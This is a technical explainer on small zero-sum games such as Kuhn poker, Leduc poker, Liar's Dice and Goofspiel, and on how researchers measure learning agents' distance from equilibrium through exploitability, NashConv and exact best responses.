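# Small zero-sum games as tests of equilibrium play and exploitability in learning agents

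## What are small zero-sum games, and why are learning agents tested on them?

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Examples include chess, Go, two-player poker, rock-paper-scissors, and a handful of toy card and dice games. Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn devised in 1950, has a deck of three cards and at most three decisions in a hand. Leduc poker has six cards, and the versions of Liar's Dice that researchers use have one die per player.

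Computer scientists use these small games to test learning agents, which are programs that improve their play through experience. A computer can solve the games exactly, so a researcher can compare an agent's play with a known solution and work out which opponent would do the most damage to it. Neither is feasible in most games that people play for money or titles. As in serious poker, a good player of these small games has to act unpredictably and without knowing something important.

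### Rock-paper-scissors and the basic terms

In rock-paper-scissors, each player picks one of three actions. The winner scores 1, the loser scores -1, and both score 0 in a tie, so the payoffs always sum to zero.

Rock-paper-scissors has hidden information because the players move at the same time. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), a paper that introduces a software library of games, describes an equivalent game played in turns. One player writes a choice on a piece of paper and lays it face down, the other does the same, and then both turn their papers over. The second player doesn't know whether rock, paper or scissors is already on the table, so the game could be in any of three histories. Those three histories make up one **information state**. An information state is everything a player knows when it must act, so situations the player cannot tell apart share one.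 A game has **imperfect information** when some information state contains more than one history. Chess has perfect information, since both players see the whole board and every move that led to it.

A **policy**, or strategy, gives the probability of each action at each information state. It is mixed if it randomises. Because the probabilities are set for each information state, a poker player holding a queen must respond to a bet with the same probabilities whether the opponent holds a jack or a king.

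Now suppose that someone plays rock half of the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it averages 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per game against this player, while rock averages 0 and scissors −1/4. Paper is therefore the **best response**, the policy that earns the most against a given fixed opponent. A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/3. Every action then averages 0, so neither player can gain by switching. Against any other policy, the three actions' averages still sum to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive, and an opponent can come out ahead on average by playing it.

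### The minimax theorem

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, treated games with any number of players and credited John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with the theory of the two-person zero-sum case. That older theory rests on a theorem that von Neumann proved in 1928, and it gives much more than the bare existence of an equilibrium. Write $u(x, y)$ for the first player's expected payoff when the first player uses policy $x$ and the second uses $y$. In any finite two-player zero-sum game,

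$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) \;=\; \min_y \max_x u(x,y) \;=\; v .$$

On the left side, the first player reveals its policy and the opponent picks the most harmful reply. On the right side, the second player has to reveal its policy first. The two sides can differ when policies are deterministic. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, whoever announces an action first loses, so the left side is −1 and the right side is +1. With mixed policies, both sides equal 0. This common number $v$ is the **game value**, the expected payoff that the first player can guarantee and that the second player can prevent it from exceeding.

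Von Neumann's theorem concerns games written as a table of payoffs, with one row for each plan of the first player and one column for each plan of the second. A sequential game such as poker fits this form if each plan covers every situation that might arise. In Kuhn poker each player has six information states with two actions at each, so the table has 64 rows and 64 columns. Describing an agent by how it randomises over 64 plans would be awkward, but Kuhn proved in 1953 that randomising separately at each information state achieves the same results, as long as players forget nothing they have seen or done.

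For anyone testing an agent, the theorem has two practical consequences.

*An equilibrium policy guarantees at least the game value, in expectation, against any opponent.* Let $(x^*, y^*)$ be an equilibrium, with value $v = u(x^*, y^*)$ to the first player. The second player cannot gain by switching from $y^*$, and the second player's gain is the first player's loss, so $x^*$ earns at least $v$ against every $y$. This holds even if the opponent has read the policy's source code. Lanctot and colleagues give this guarantee as their reason for treating equilibrium as the goal in such games.

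*Any two equilibrium policies, one for each player, can be paired.* If $x$ comes from one equilibrium and $y'$ from another, $x$ guarantees the first player at least $v$ and $y'$ holds the first player to at most $v$. Together they produce exactly $v$, and neither player can do better by switching. A researcher can therefore train the two players separately without checking whether they reached the same equilibrium.

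Both consequences depend on there being two players whose payoffs sum to zero, and both can fail with three players, as in three-player Kuhn poker. Combining strategies from different equilibria can also fail with two players if their interests aren't opposed. For example, when two drivers must each choose a side of the road, both choosing left is an equilibrium and so is both choosing right, but if one chooses left and the other right, they collide.

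### Kuhn poker

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Kuhn wrote that poker as actually played was far too complex for a complete analysis at the time. He regarded the difficulty as computational, and he simplified the game to reduce the numbers involved while keeping bluffing.

The deck consists of a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts an ante of one chip into the pot and receives one card. The third card stays face down.

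1. The first player checks (passes without betting) or bets one chip.
2. After a bet, the second player folds, which surrenders the pot, or calls by matching the chip.
3. After a check, the second player may check as well, or may bet one chip. If the second player bets, the first player must fold or call.
4. If nobody has folded, the players show their cards and the higher card takes the pot.

A player thus wins or loses one chip if both check or somebody folds, and two chips if a bet meets a call.

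The equilibria look like this, with $a$ standing for any number from 0 to 1/3.

| Card | First player, opening | First player, facing a bet after checking | Second player, after a check | Second player, facing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | bets with probability $a$ | folds | bets with probability 1/3 | folds |
| Queen | checks | calls with probability $a + 1/3$ | checks | calls with probability 1/3 |
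| King | bets with probability $3a$ | calls | bets | calls |

The twelve entries correspond to the game's twelve information states. The second player has a single equilibrium policy, while the first player has infinitely many, one for each value of $a$. By the pairing property, these are all equally good against the second player's equilibrium policy. An agent that opens with a bet on a tenth of its jacks may therefore be playing as correctly as one that bets on three tenths of them, as long as each plays its kings and queens with the probabilities set by its own value of $a$.

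The value of the game is −1/18, which can be verified card by card against the second player's equilibrium policy. A first player with the jack loses its ante if it checks. If it bets, it breaks even against a queen, which folds twice as often as it calls (2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0), and loses 2 to a king, so it again averages −1. With the king, the first player averages 7/6 whether it bets or checks. With the queen, it checks and averages −1/3. Each card comes up a third of the time, so the first player's expected result is (−1 − 1/3 + 7/6)/3 = −1/18 per hand, or between five and six chips lost in a hundred hands. The rules otherwise treat both players equally, so this deficit comes from having to act first.

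Those calculations show a general pattern in which all the actions that an equilibrium policy mixes between earn the same expected payoff. For example, suppose the second player holds a queen and faces a bet. The first player bets jacks with probability $a$ and kings with probability $3a$, so a bet comes from a king three times out of four. Calling yields 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1. Folding also yields −1, the lost ante. The payoffs are the same when the first player checks a queen and then faces a bet, because the second player bets a third of its jacks and all of its kings, which is again a ratio of one to three.

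So a player at equilibrium has no immediate reason to prefer its own probabilities to any others. A player holding the queen would do just as well, against this particular opponent, by always calling or by never calling. The equilibrium calling rate is 1/3 because an opponent holding the jack would profit from betting if calls were less frequent and would stop betting if they were more frequent. This is a problem for an agent that learns from reward, since at the equilibrium its own winnings don't indicate which probabilities to keep.

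### Why the bluff has to be random

In Kuhn poker, a bet with the jack is a bluff because it can never win at the showdown and makes money only if the opponent folds. At equilibrium, a second player holding the jack bluffs a third of the time after the first player checks.

If the second player never bluffs, a bet after a check can only mean a king, so the first player can fold every queen to it and lose nothing extra. If the rest of the second player's policy stays at equilibrium and the first player responds as well as possible, the first player's expectation rises from −1/18 to +1/18. If instead the second player bluffs with every jack, a bet is equally likely to come from a jack or a king. Calling with a queen then breaks even, while folding loses one chip, so the first player always calls and every bluff loses double. The first player also gains by checking with a king, because the second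 player will then bet with a jack. The first player's expectation becomes +1/6, so bluffing with every jack hurts the second player more than never bluffing.

As far as the opponent can tell, the probability of a bluff must be 1/3 each time the player holds a jack. A player who bluffed with exactly every third jack would have the correct average but would still lose money to an opponent who counted, because that opponent could call when a bluff was due and fold otherwise.

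The first player can play an equilibrium without bluffing. At $a = 0$ it starts by checking every card, including the king, because a bet made only with kings would reveal the card. It must still randomise when it holds the queen and faces a bet, calling a third of the time. A fixed-action player that always checks first and then calls a bet only with the king follows this equilibrium at five of its six information states. The exception is the queen facing a bet, which it always folds. The second player can exploit this by always betting with the jack. That bet wins one chip against a queen and loses two against a king, for an average loss of half a chip, while checking loses one chip.

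### Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel

Kuhn poker is very small, and a few larger games have also become standard tests. The figures below come from the size tables in *Minimizing Weighted Counterfactual Regret with Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2024), except those for Liar's Dice, which come from *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025). The rock-paper-scissors row is for the version with face-down papers.

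| Game | What the opponent hides | Information states | Possible complete plays | Most histories in one information state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | its choice | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Kuhn poker | one card of three | 12 | 30 | 2 |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards, hidden bids | its earlier and current bids | 162 | 576 | 14 |
| Leduc poker | one card of six | 936 | 5,520 | 5 |
| Liar's Dice, one six-sided die each | its die | 24,576 | 147,420 | 6 |

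Southey, Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta built **Leduc poker** (or Leduc hold'em) to keep the strategic elements of Texas hold'em in a game of manageable size (*Bayes' Bluff*, 2005). The deck has two suits of three cards each. Each player antes one chip and receives one private card, and a first betting round follows with bets of two chips. The dealer then turns up one shared card, and a second round follows with bets of four chips. Each round allows at most one bet and one raise. A player whose private card pairs the shared card wins; otherwise the higher card wins.

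A jack is nearly worthless in the first round but becomes the best possible hand if the shared card is the other jack. A player therefore has to consider how the shared card might change the value of their own card, and remember what the opponent's first-round betting revealed. A player can also lose 13 chips in a single hand, compared with at most two in Kuhn poker.

In **Liar's Dice**, each player rolls a die in secret, and the players then take turns bidding on what the two dice show together, such as "at least two fours". Each bid must be higher than the last. Instead of bidding, a player may call the opponent a liar, and both then show their dice. The caller wins if the last bid was false and loses if it was true. In the version described in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019), the highest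 face is wild and counts as any number, and the winner takes one point from the loser. There is no pot to build up and no option to fold for a smaller loss, but players can still bluff by claiming more than their die supports, and every honest bid reveals something about the bidder's die.

These counts can be derived by hand, which is useful because papers disagree about them. Liar's Dice with six-sided dice has twelve possible bids (one or two dice, six faces). Since bids only go up, the set of bids made so far determines the bidding history, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 histories. Multiplying by the six possible values of a player's own die gives 24,576 information states. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses four-sided dice, which give 2⁸ × 4 = 1,024. In Leduc poker, each betting round has six decision points, so the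 six possible private cards give 36 information states in the first round. That round can end without a fold in five ways, and five cards remain that could be the public card, so the second round adds 6 × 5 × 5 × 6 = 900, for a total of 936.

*Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025), however, lists Leduc poker with 288 information states. It probably treats cards of the same rank, such as the two jacks, as identical because suits never matter in Leduc, which gives 3 × 6 + 3 × 3 × 5 × 6 = 288. The two counts describe the same strategic problem, but a learner that starts with the larger version has to learn that suits are irrelevant. Both poker games also have versions with larger decks, so the name alone does not always identify the game used.

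**Goofspiel** adds repeated simultaneous moves and a budget. Each player holds an identical set of numbered cards and uses them to bid for prizes, one per round. Both players bid at once, the higher card takes the prize, and both cards are discarded. In the usual research version the prizes come up in a fixed order, which removes luck and leaves only uncertainty about the other player. Players still need to randomize their bids. For example, if the prizes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order, a player who always bids the card equal to the prize loses by six points to four to an opponent who bids the 1 on the first prize and then bids one higher than that player's card each round. Lockhart and colleagues used a harder variant in which players learn only who won each bid, not which card the opponent played. Having fewer information states doesn't necessarily make a game easier. With four cards,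 hiding the bids lowers the number of information states from 270 to 162, because players can distinguish fewer situations, but the largest one grows from eight histories to fourteen.

### Reasons for testing on them

Southey and colleagues used a small game, Leduc poker, to test opponent modelling, in which a program tries to learn another player's weaknesses during play and profit from them. Winnings alone would have been hard to interpret, since it isn't obvious whether a given profit against a given opponent is good. In Leduc poker, they could compute an exact equilibrium policy, which they named Opti, and the exact best response to each opponent they had generated. The best response's winnings set a ceiling for the learning programs, and Opti's winnings served as a cautious baseline because Opti makes no attempt to exploit anyone. The researchers noted that even computing a best response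 was far from trivial in Texas hold'em, which has roughly 10¹⁸ states.

Small zero-sum games are useful for testing learning agents mainly because both an exact equilibrium and the worst opponent for a given agent can be computed. For Kuhn poker, the equilibrium is given by a formula. For the other games in the table, a computer can find one by linear programming. It can also find the best response to any fixed policy by searching the whole game tree and choosing the most profitable action at each information state. The agent's exploitability is roughly what this best-responding opponent wins on average, so it measures the agent's hidden weaknesses without relying on a skilled human or program to find them.

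The runs also take little compute, and some research designs depend on that. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the code of game-solving algorithms and kept the variants that came closest to equilibrium. They calculated an exact score for each candidate on four training games, including two-player Leduc poker, Goofspiel with four cards and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice, then tested the variants they kept on fourteen further games. Such a search needs a fast score that doesn't depend on luck, whereas evaluation by sampled poker hands is slow and does depend on luck.

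Kuhn poker and noughts and crosses both need little compute, but Kuhn poker is the more useful test because any deterministic policy for it can be exploited, while a deterministic policy is enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly. The difference also affects which methods work. Tree search in the style of AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing itself, excels when both sides see the whole board. Its standard form cannot minimise exploitability in poker-like games, according to Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) gives much the same reason for using small poker games with language models: they remain tractable while keeping hidden information, chance and decisions that build on one another.

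For a long time, each research group wrote its own versions of these games. OpenSpiel, which Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2019, is a free library that put more than twenty games in one place, including Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel, along with algorithms for solving them and computing best responses. Two groups that use this shared code to report results for Leduc poker are likely to mean the same rules. *NashPG* (2025) measured the sizes of Kuhn and Leduc poker with an OpenSpiel script that visits every node of the game tree. Both of the 2026 projects by Li and colleagues also run on OpenSpiel, and the more recent one uses fifty of its games.

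## How is an agent's distance from equilibrium measured?

Researchers usually measure an agent's distance from equilibrium by how much payoff each player could gain by switching from its current policy to a best response. The agent is further from equilibrium when these possible gains are larger.

### NashConv and exploitability

Let $\pi = (\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be the policies that an agent uses in the two seats, and let $u_i(\pi)$ be player $i$'s expected payoff when both players follow them. **NashConv** is the sum, over players, of what each could gain by switching to a best response while the other player's policy, written $\pi_{-i}$, stays the same:

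$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) \;=\; \sum_{i} \Big[ \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi) \Big].$$

No term in NashConv can be negative, because a player can always keep its current policy. The sum is zero exactly when $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium. **Exploitability** is NashConv divided by two.

In a two-player zero-sum game, $u_1 = u$ and $u_2 = -u$, so the two $u_i(\pi)$ terms cancel:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[ \max_{x} u(x, \pi_2) - \min_{y} u(\pi_1, y) \Big].$$

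In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) use this formula and explain it as the expected winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays each seat half the time. That opponent wins $\max_x u(x,\pi_2)$ as first player and $-\min_y u(\pi_1,y)$ as second player.

A rock-paper-scissors agent might play rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. Against it, rock averages 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 a round, scissors averages 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and paper averages 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The agent therefore loses an average of 0.3 a round to an opponent who always plays paper. If it uses the same policy in both seats, its NashConv is 0.6 and its exploitability is 0.3. An agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible.

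Exploitability is measured for a pair of policies, one for each seat. If the agent keeps (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in the first seat but plays the equilibrium in the second, its exploitability falls to 0.15, even though its play in the first seat has not improved.

### Why a low score limits the worst-case loss

The gains that make up NashConv can be misleading about which player is weak. Suppose the first player always plays rock and the second always plays paper. The first player could gain 2 by switching to scissors, while the second could gain nothing because paper already beats rock. But always playing paper is just as bad a policy as always playing rock.

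Splitting the same total differently removes this problem. Adding and subtracting the game value $v$ gives

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) \;=\; \big[\, v - \min_y u(\pi_1, y) \,\big] \;+\; \big[\, \max_x u(x, \pi_2) - v \,\big].$$

The left bracket is the first player's shortfall, the gap between the game value $v$ and what $\pi_1$ earns against its worst-case opponent. It depends only on $\pi_1$. The right bracket is the second player's shortfall and depends only on $\pi_2$. Neither shortfall can be negative. By the minimax theorem, $v$ is the most that any first-player policy can guarantee, so $\min_y u(\pi_1,y)$ is at most $v$. It is also the lowest limit that any second-player policy can place on the first player's payoff, so $\max_x u(x,\pi_2)$ is at least $v$. In the rock-against-paper example, both shortfalls are 1.

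Neither shortfall is negative, so neither can be larger than their sum, the NashConv. An agent whose NashConv is $\varepsilon$ therefore earns on average at least $v - \varepsilon$ as first player and at least $-v - \varepsilon$ as second player against any opponent. If it plays both seats equally often, the game value cancels and its average loss is at most $\varepsilon/2$, which is its exploitability. For example, an agent with exploitability 0.01 chips in Kuhn poker has a NashConv of 0.02, so as first player it loses at most 1/18 + 0.02 chips a hand on average. It can lose more than this in a run of bad cards, because the bound applies only to expected payoffs.

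The game value $v$ cancels out of the exploitability score. Computing the score requires two best responses but not an equilibrium, so a researcher can score an agent in a game that nobody has solved. The researcher needs $v$ only to work out how much each player position contributes to the total.

### Computing an exact best response

For a small game, a program finds the best response to an agent as follows.

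1. Fix the agent's policy at every information state. The agent's actions then work like extra random events in the game, and the responder is the only player left with decisions to make.
2. For every history in which the responder has to act, multiply together the probabilities of the deal and of the agent's actions so far. This product is the history's weight. The responder's own probabilities stay out of it.
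3. Start with the responder's last possible decisions. At each information state, take each action in turn, multiply the expected payoff that follows it in each history by that history's weight, and add up the results. Keep the action with the highest total.
4. Move back to the responder's previous decision, treat the later choices as settled, and repeat until the start of the game. The total there is the most that any opponent can win on average in that seat.

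The responder never needs to randomise, because the payoff of a mixture is an average of the payoffs of the actions in it and cannot be higher than the highest of those payoffs.

The fixed-action player in Kuhn poker always checks first and then calls a bet only with the king. Each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6. Since this player checks with every card, every history the second player sees after a check also has weight 1/6.

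| Second player's card | First player may hold | Weighted total for checking | Weighted total for betting | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | queen or king | (−1 − 1)/6 = −1/3 | (1 − 2)/6 = −1/6 | bet |
| Queen | jack or king | (1 − 1)/6 = 0 | (1 − 2)/6 = −1/6 | check |
| King | jack or queen | (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3 | (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3 | bet (or check) |

The king earns the same whether the second player bets or checks, because the fixed-action player folds both of its other cards to a bet. The best response is to bet the jack and king and check the queen. The jack, queen and king then contribute −1/6 + 0 + 1/3 = 1/6 of a chip per hand. Against equilibrium play the second player can win only 1/18, so the fixed-action player's shortfall is 1/6 − 1/18 = 1/9. The second player's three information states facing an opening bet have zero weight because this opponent never opens with a bet, so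 its choices there don't affect the result.

Step 3 requires one action for the whole information state. A program that chose separately for each hidden card would in effect let the responder see the first player's card. For instance, a responder holding the jack would bet if the first player had the queen and check if the first player had the king. It would then win 1/3 of a chip per hand from the fixed-action player, twice the true figure. Even equilibrium play would look exploitable. The first player's equilibrium policy with no opening bets ($a = 0$) loses 1/18 of a chip per hand to a correctly computed best response, but would lose 2/9 to a responder that could see the card.

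The fixed-action player's opponent decides only once per hand, so a different example is needed to show why the program works backwards. If the agent picks every action uniformly at random and the responder moves first with the queen, the responder's last possible decision comes after it has checked and the agent has bet. The agent is equally likely to have the jack or the king, so calling averages 0. Folding loses 1, so the responder calls. At the opening, checking therefore averages 0 whatever the agent does next. Betting wins one chip half of the time, when the agent folds, and breaks even on average when the agent calls. That averages 1/2, so the responder bets. The same steps give −1/2 with the jack and 3/2 with the king, and the average over the three cards is 1/2 a chip per hand. In the second seat, the best response to random play wins an average of 5/12. NashConv is therefore 1/2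 + 5/12 = 11/12, and exploitability is half of that, 11/24, or 0.4583.

Li and colleagues found best responses by linear programming instead of a backward pass, and the two methods give the same value. Both methods must cover the entire game. When that is impossible, researchers use approximate best responses, which can miss weaknesses and make an agent look less exploitable than it is.

### Scoring conventions

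The figure for random play is a useful check on published results, because papers define "exploitability" differently. Rudolph and colleagues halve the sum of the gains. Li and colleagues divide it by the number of players, which is the same in a two-player game. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, average the two best-response payoffs without subtracting what the players currently earn, which also gives the same number in a zero-sum game because those earnings cancel.

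In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) use "exploitability" to mean the full sum, NashConv. They divide it by twice the payoff range, which is the gap between the largest and smallest entries in the payoff table. Payoffs in rock-paper-scissors run from −1 to 1, so the range is 2 and the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) would score 0.15 instead of 0.3. They count an answer as a success if it scores below 0.10, which means half of NashConv is less than a tenth of the payoff range.

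A paper's definition of exploitability doesn't always show whether it means NashConv or half of it. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026), which describes a library of fast game simulators, defines exploitability as the net gain of an optimal policy playing against the agent's, which could mean either. But it reports 0.4583 for uniform random play in Kuhn poker and 2.3736 in Leduc poker. The Kuhn figure is the 11/24 calculated above, so these values must be half of NashConv. A paper that gives 0.9167 and 4.7472 for the same policy is reporting NashConv.

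Li and colleagues give more reference points, all in the halved convention. The tree search in the table is a standard version of the kind AlphaZero uses, but it runs random playouts instead of using a neural network, with 1,000 simulations per decision. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is the usual algorithm for solving such games.

| Policy | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice, one six-sided die each |
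|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0.4583 | 2.3736 | 0.7807 |
| Tree search | 0.1698 | 1.5171 | 0.5700 |
| CFR, 100 iterations | 0.0082 | 0.0957 | 0.0224 |

Raw scores from different games are not comparable, because the stakes differ and are much higher in Leduc poker. Dividing each score by the score for random play in the same game roughly corrects for this. After 100 iterations, CFR's score is 1.8% of the random-play score in Kuhn poker, 4.0% in Leduc and 2.9% in Liar's Dice, so its raw score of 0.0957 in Leduc is less of an outlier than it seems.

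Researchers often report results from full-sized poker in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards. Brown and colleagues report that their program ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim by 165 thousandths per hand. By comparison, a player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 thousandths per hand to an opponent who never folds, if the small blind is half the big blind. ReBeL's 165 is a match result, but researchers also report exploitability in this unit, so readers can't tell from the unit alone which was measured. Scores for Kuhn and Leduc poker, which have no blinds, are normally in chips.

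### Turning an agent into a policy that a program can score

The best-response computation needs a table with the probability of every action at every information state. Few learning agents store their policy as a table. For a neural network, a program builds the table by feeding each information state (936 in Leduc poker) to the network and recording the output.

The list has to include situations that never arise in the agent's own games. Suppose an agent learned to play second in Kuhn poker against opponents who never opened with a bet, so it now folds to every opening bet. Its training results could look perfect, but a best responder would bet with every card and win a chip every hand.

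Some agents have no action probabilities to extract. For example, a learner that estimates the value of each action and always takes the highest-valued one has a deterministic policy. Rudolph and colleagues point out that any such policy is maximally exploitable in rock-paper-scissors, however long the agent trains.

#### Average or last policy

Many training methods produce a series of policies, and the last one isn't necessarily the one to score. In fictitious play, each new policy is a best response to the average of the earlier ones. In double oracle, each new policy is a best response to an equilibrium among the policies found so far. Rudolph and colleagues note that neither of these methods, nor CFR, is guaranteed to converge in its last policy. The guarantees cover an average or a weighted mixture of the series, so a researcher should score that instead. For example, a learner that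 cycles through pure rock, pure paper and pure scissors has an exploitability of 1 at every moment, but the average of its policies over a full cycle has an exploitability of 0.

Rudolph and colleagues describe fictitious play's average as a player who picks one of the earlier policies at random before each game and follows it until the game ends. In games with several moves, averaging the policies' tables entry by entry can produce a different player. Suppose training in Kuhn poker produced two policies for the first player. One always bets the queen, but its table still has an unused entry that says to fold if the player has checked a queen and faces a bet. The other always checks the queen and then calls any bet. A player who picks one of the two before each game checks a queen only when following the second policy, and so always calls a bet afterwards. The entry-by-entry average would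 call only half the time. The correct method weights each policy's probabilities at an information state by how likely that policy's own actions are to lead there.

#### Agents that search during play

A search-based agent computes its move only when it has to act, and two searches from the same information state can produce different results. Li and colleagues therefore ran their search agents 20 times at each information state and recorded the average probabilities in a table. For ReBeL, which also searches during play, Brown and colleagues averaged over 1,024 playthroughs of Liar's Dice.

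Measuring a single run of ReBeL would be meaningless, because its guarantee applies to its play averaged over runs. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which scissors doubles the stakes and the equilibrium strategy is to play rock 40% of the time. A search in this game may return "always rock", as long as it does so in 40% of runs. If that output were scored by itself, it would lose every game to paper.

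Averaging over a limited number of runs leaves errors in the table, which push the score upwards because the best responder is computed from the completed table and exploits accidental imbalances as well as real ones. (Mathematically, exploitability is a convex function of the average policy, so noise can only raise its expected value.) Brown and colleagues therefore describe their figures as upper bounds. They report 0.024 for ReBeL in Liar's Dice with one six-sided die each, compared with 0.002 for CFR run on the whole game, and an unknown part of that gap is sampling noise.

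The effect can be large. A rock-paper-scissors agent whose searches each return a single action, with all three equally likely, has a true exploitability of zero. But a table built from 20 searches would score nearly 0.2 on average, and one built from 1,024 would still score between 0.02 and 0.03. The problem should be milder for Li and colleagues, whose searches return a spread of probabilities instead of one action, and they call the added variance minor. The small error margins on their scores can't confirm this, because every repetition has the same upward bias.

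### Distance in probabilities and distance in payoff

Small games have known equilibria, but comparing an agent's probabilities with the equilibrium ones is unreliable in Kuhn poker because the first player has a family of equilibrium policies. With $a = 0$ the first player never opens by betting a king, and with $a = 1/3$ it always does, yet neither policy has any shortfall.

Checking whether each probability falls within the range that equilibria allow doesn't measure the distance either. Suppose the first player bets a third of its jacks, never bets a king, calls with a third of its queens, and otherwise follows the equilibrium table. Each of these numbers is correct for some value of $a$, but no single value fits them all. This player only opens with a bet when it holds a jack, so the second player can call with a queen as safely as with a king. The best response wins 1/6 of a chip per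 hand, the same amount the fixed-action player loses. Other entries in the table can have no effect. At $a = 1/3$, for example, the first player bets every king, so it never uses its probability of calling with a king after checking.

A policy whose probabilities are very close to an equilibrium's has low exploitability, because expected payoffs change gradually as probabilities change. But a policy with low exploitability can be far from equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins the stake if the coins match while the other wins it if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads half of the time. A player who always shows heads is far from this equilibrium, but if the stake is a thousandth of a chip, that player can't lose more than a thousandth of a chip per game.

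Nie and colleagues use the same game to show that a solver's answers are an unreliable standard. They first prove that exploitability changes smoothly with the payoffs. If both players' policies stay fixed and no entry in the payoff table changes by more than $\delta$, each best-response payoff also changes by at most $\delta$, because it is an average of table entries. NashConv therefore changes by at most $2\delta$, and exploitability by at most $\delta$.

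A solver's chosen equilibrium, by contrast, can change abruptly when the payoffs change only slightly. For any stake above zero, however small, the solver must return a policy of playing heads half of the time for both players. At a stake of zero, every policy is an equilibrium, and a common kind of linear-programming solver, which breaks ties in favour of an extreme solution, will return a pure action. Its recommended probability of heads jumps from 1/2 to 0 or 1, while the exploitability of every pair of policies barely changes. Nie and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, rewarding a language model for low exploitability might carry over to new payoffs better than training it to copy a solver's answers, though they add that the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

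Exploitability discards some information that the probabilities contain. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker makes one mistake, calling opening bets with the jack. A first player using the $a = 0$ equilibrium never opens with a bet, so it gains nothing from the mistake and still loses an average of 1/18 per hand. With the $a = 1/3$ equilibrium, it bets every king, wins an extra chip when the opponent calls with the jack, and wins an average of 1/9 per hand.

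## Why do match results not show whether an agent can be exploited?

An agent can break even against an equilibrium policy, however long the match, and still lose heavily to another opponent. Counting an agent's winnings in a long match against a strong opponent therefore does not show whether it can be exploited, even in a small game, where that opponent can be an exact equilibrium policy.

### Breaking even against an equilibrium

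A first player earns exactly the game value $v$ against the second player's equilibrium policy $y^*$ if every action it takes is a best response to $y^*$, however often it takes each one. To be at equilibrium, the first player must also take these actions with the right frequencies, but $y^*$ is fixed, so the wrong frequencies don't lower the first player's payoff.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock breaks even on average against a player who picks uniformly at random, but loses every round to one who always picks paper. The results of a million rounds against the random player would not show that the rock player's exploitability is 1.

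Suppose the fixed-action player in Kuhn poker, which calls a bet only with the king, plays against the equilibrium second player. After a check, the second player always bets with the king and bets a third of the time with the jack. The six equally likely deals turn out as follows.

| First player's card | Second player's card | Play | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | both check | −1 |
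| Jack | King | second player bets, first folds | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | second player bluffs a third of the time and first folds; otherwise both check | 1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 |
| Queen | King | second player bets, first folds | −1 |
| King | Jack | second player bluffs a third of the time and first calls; otherwise both check | 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3 |
| King | Queen | both check | 1 |

The results add up to −1/3. Dividing by six gives −1/18 per hand, which is the game value. A best-responding opponent would win 1/6 per hand against the same player, three times as much.

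The fixed-action player errs by never calling with the queen. If it called with probability $c$, its average would rise to $1/3 + c$ when the opponent holds the jack and fall to $-1 - c$ when the opponent holds the king. The $c$ cancels when the two cases are averaged, so the player's average result against this opponent is the same however often it calls with the queen.

### Mistakes that cost something and mistakes that don't

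An equilibrium opponent does punish some mistakes. If the fixed-action player also folded its kings to a bet, its average winnings with a king against a jack would drop from 4/3 chips to 1/3. That deal occurs one time in six, so the player's expected loss would grow from 1/18 to 2/9 of a chip per hand, and a long enough match would show this larger loss.

Bluffing at the wrong rate is different. Take a first player that follows the $a = 0$ equilibrium except that it opens with a bet on a fraction $b$ of its jacks. Against the equilibrium second player it loses 1/18 per hand for every value of $b$, because a jack averages −1 there whether it bets or checks. Against a best response it loses

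$$\frac{1}{18} + \frac{b}{3}$$

per hand, since its opening bets always mean a jack and the opponent can safely call them with a queen. A player that bluffs with every jack therefore loses 7/18 per hand to its worst opponent, seven times what it loses to the equilibrium.

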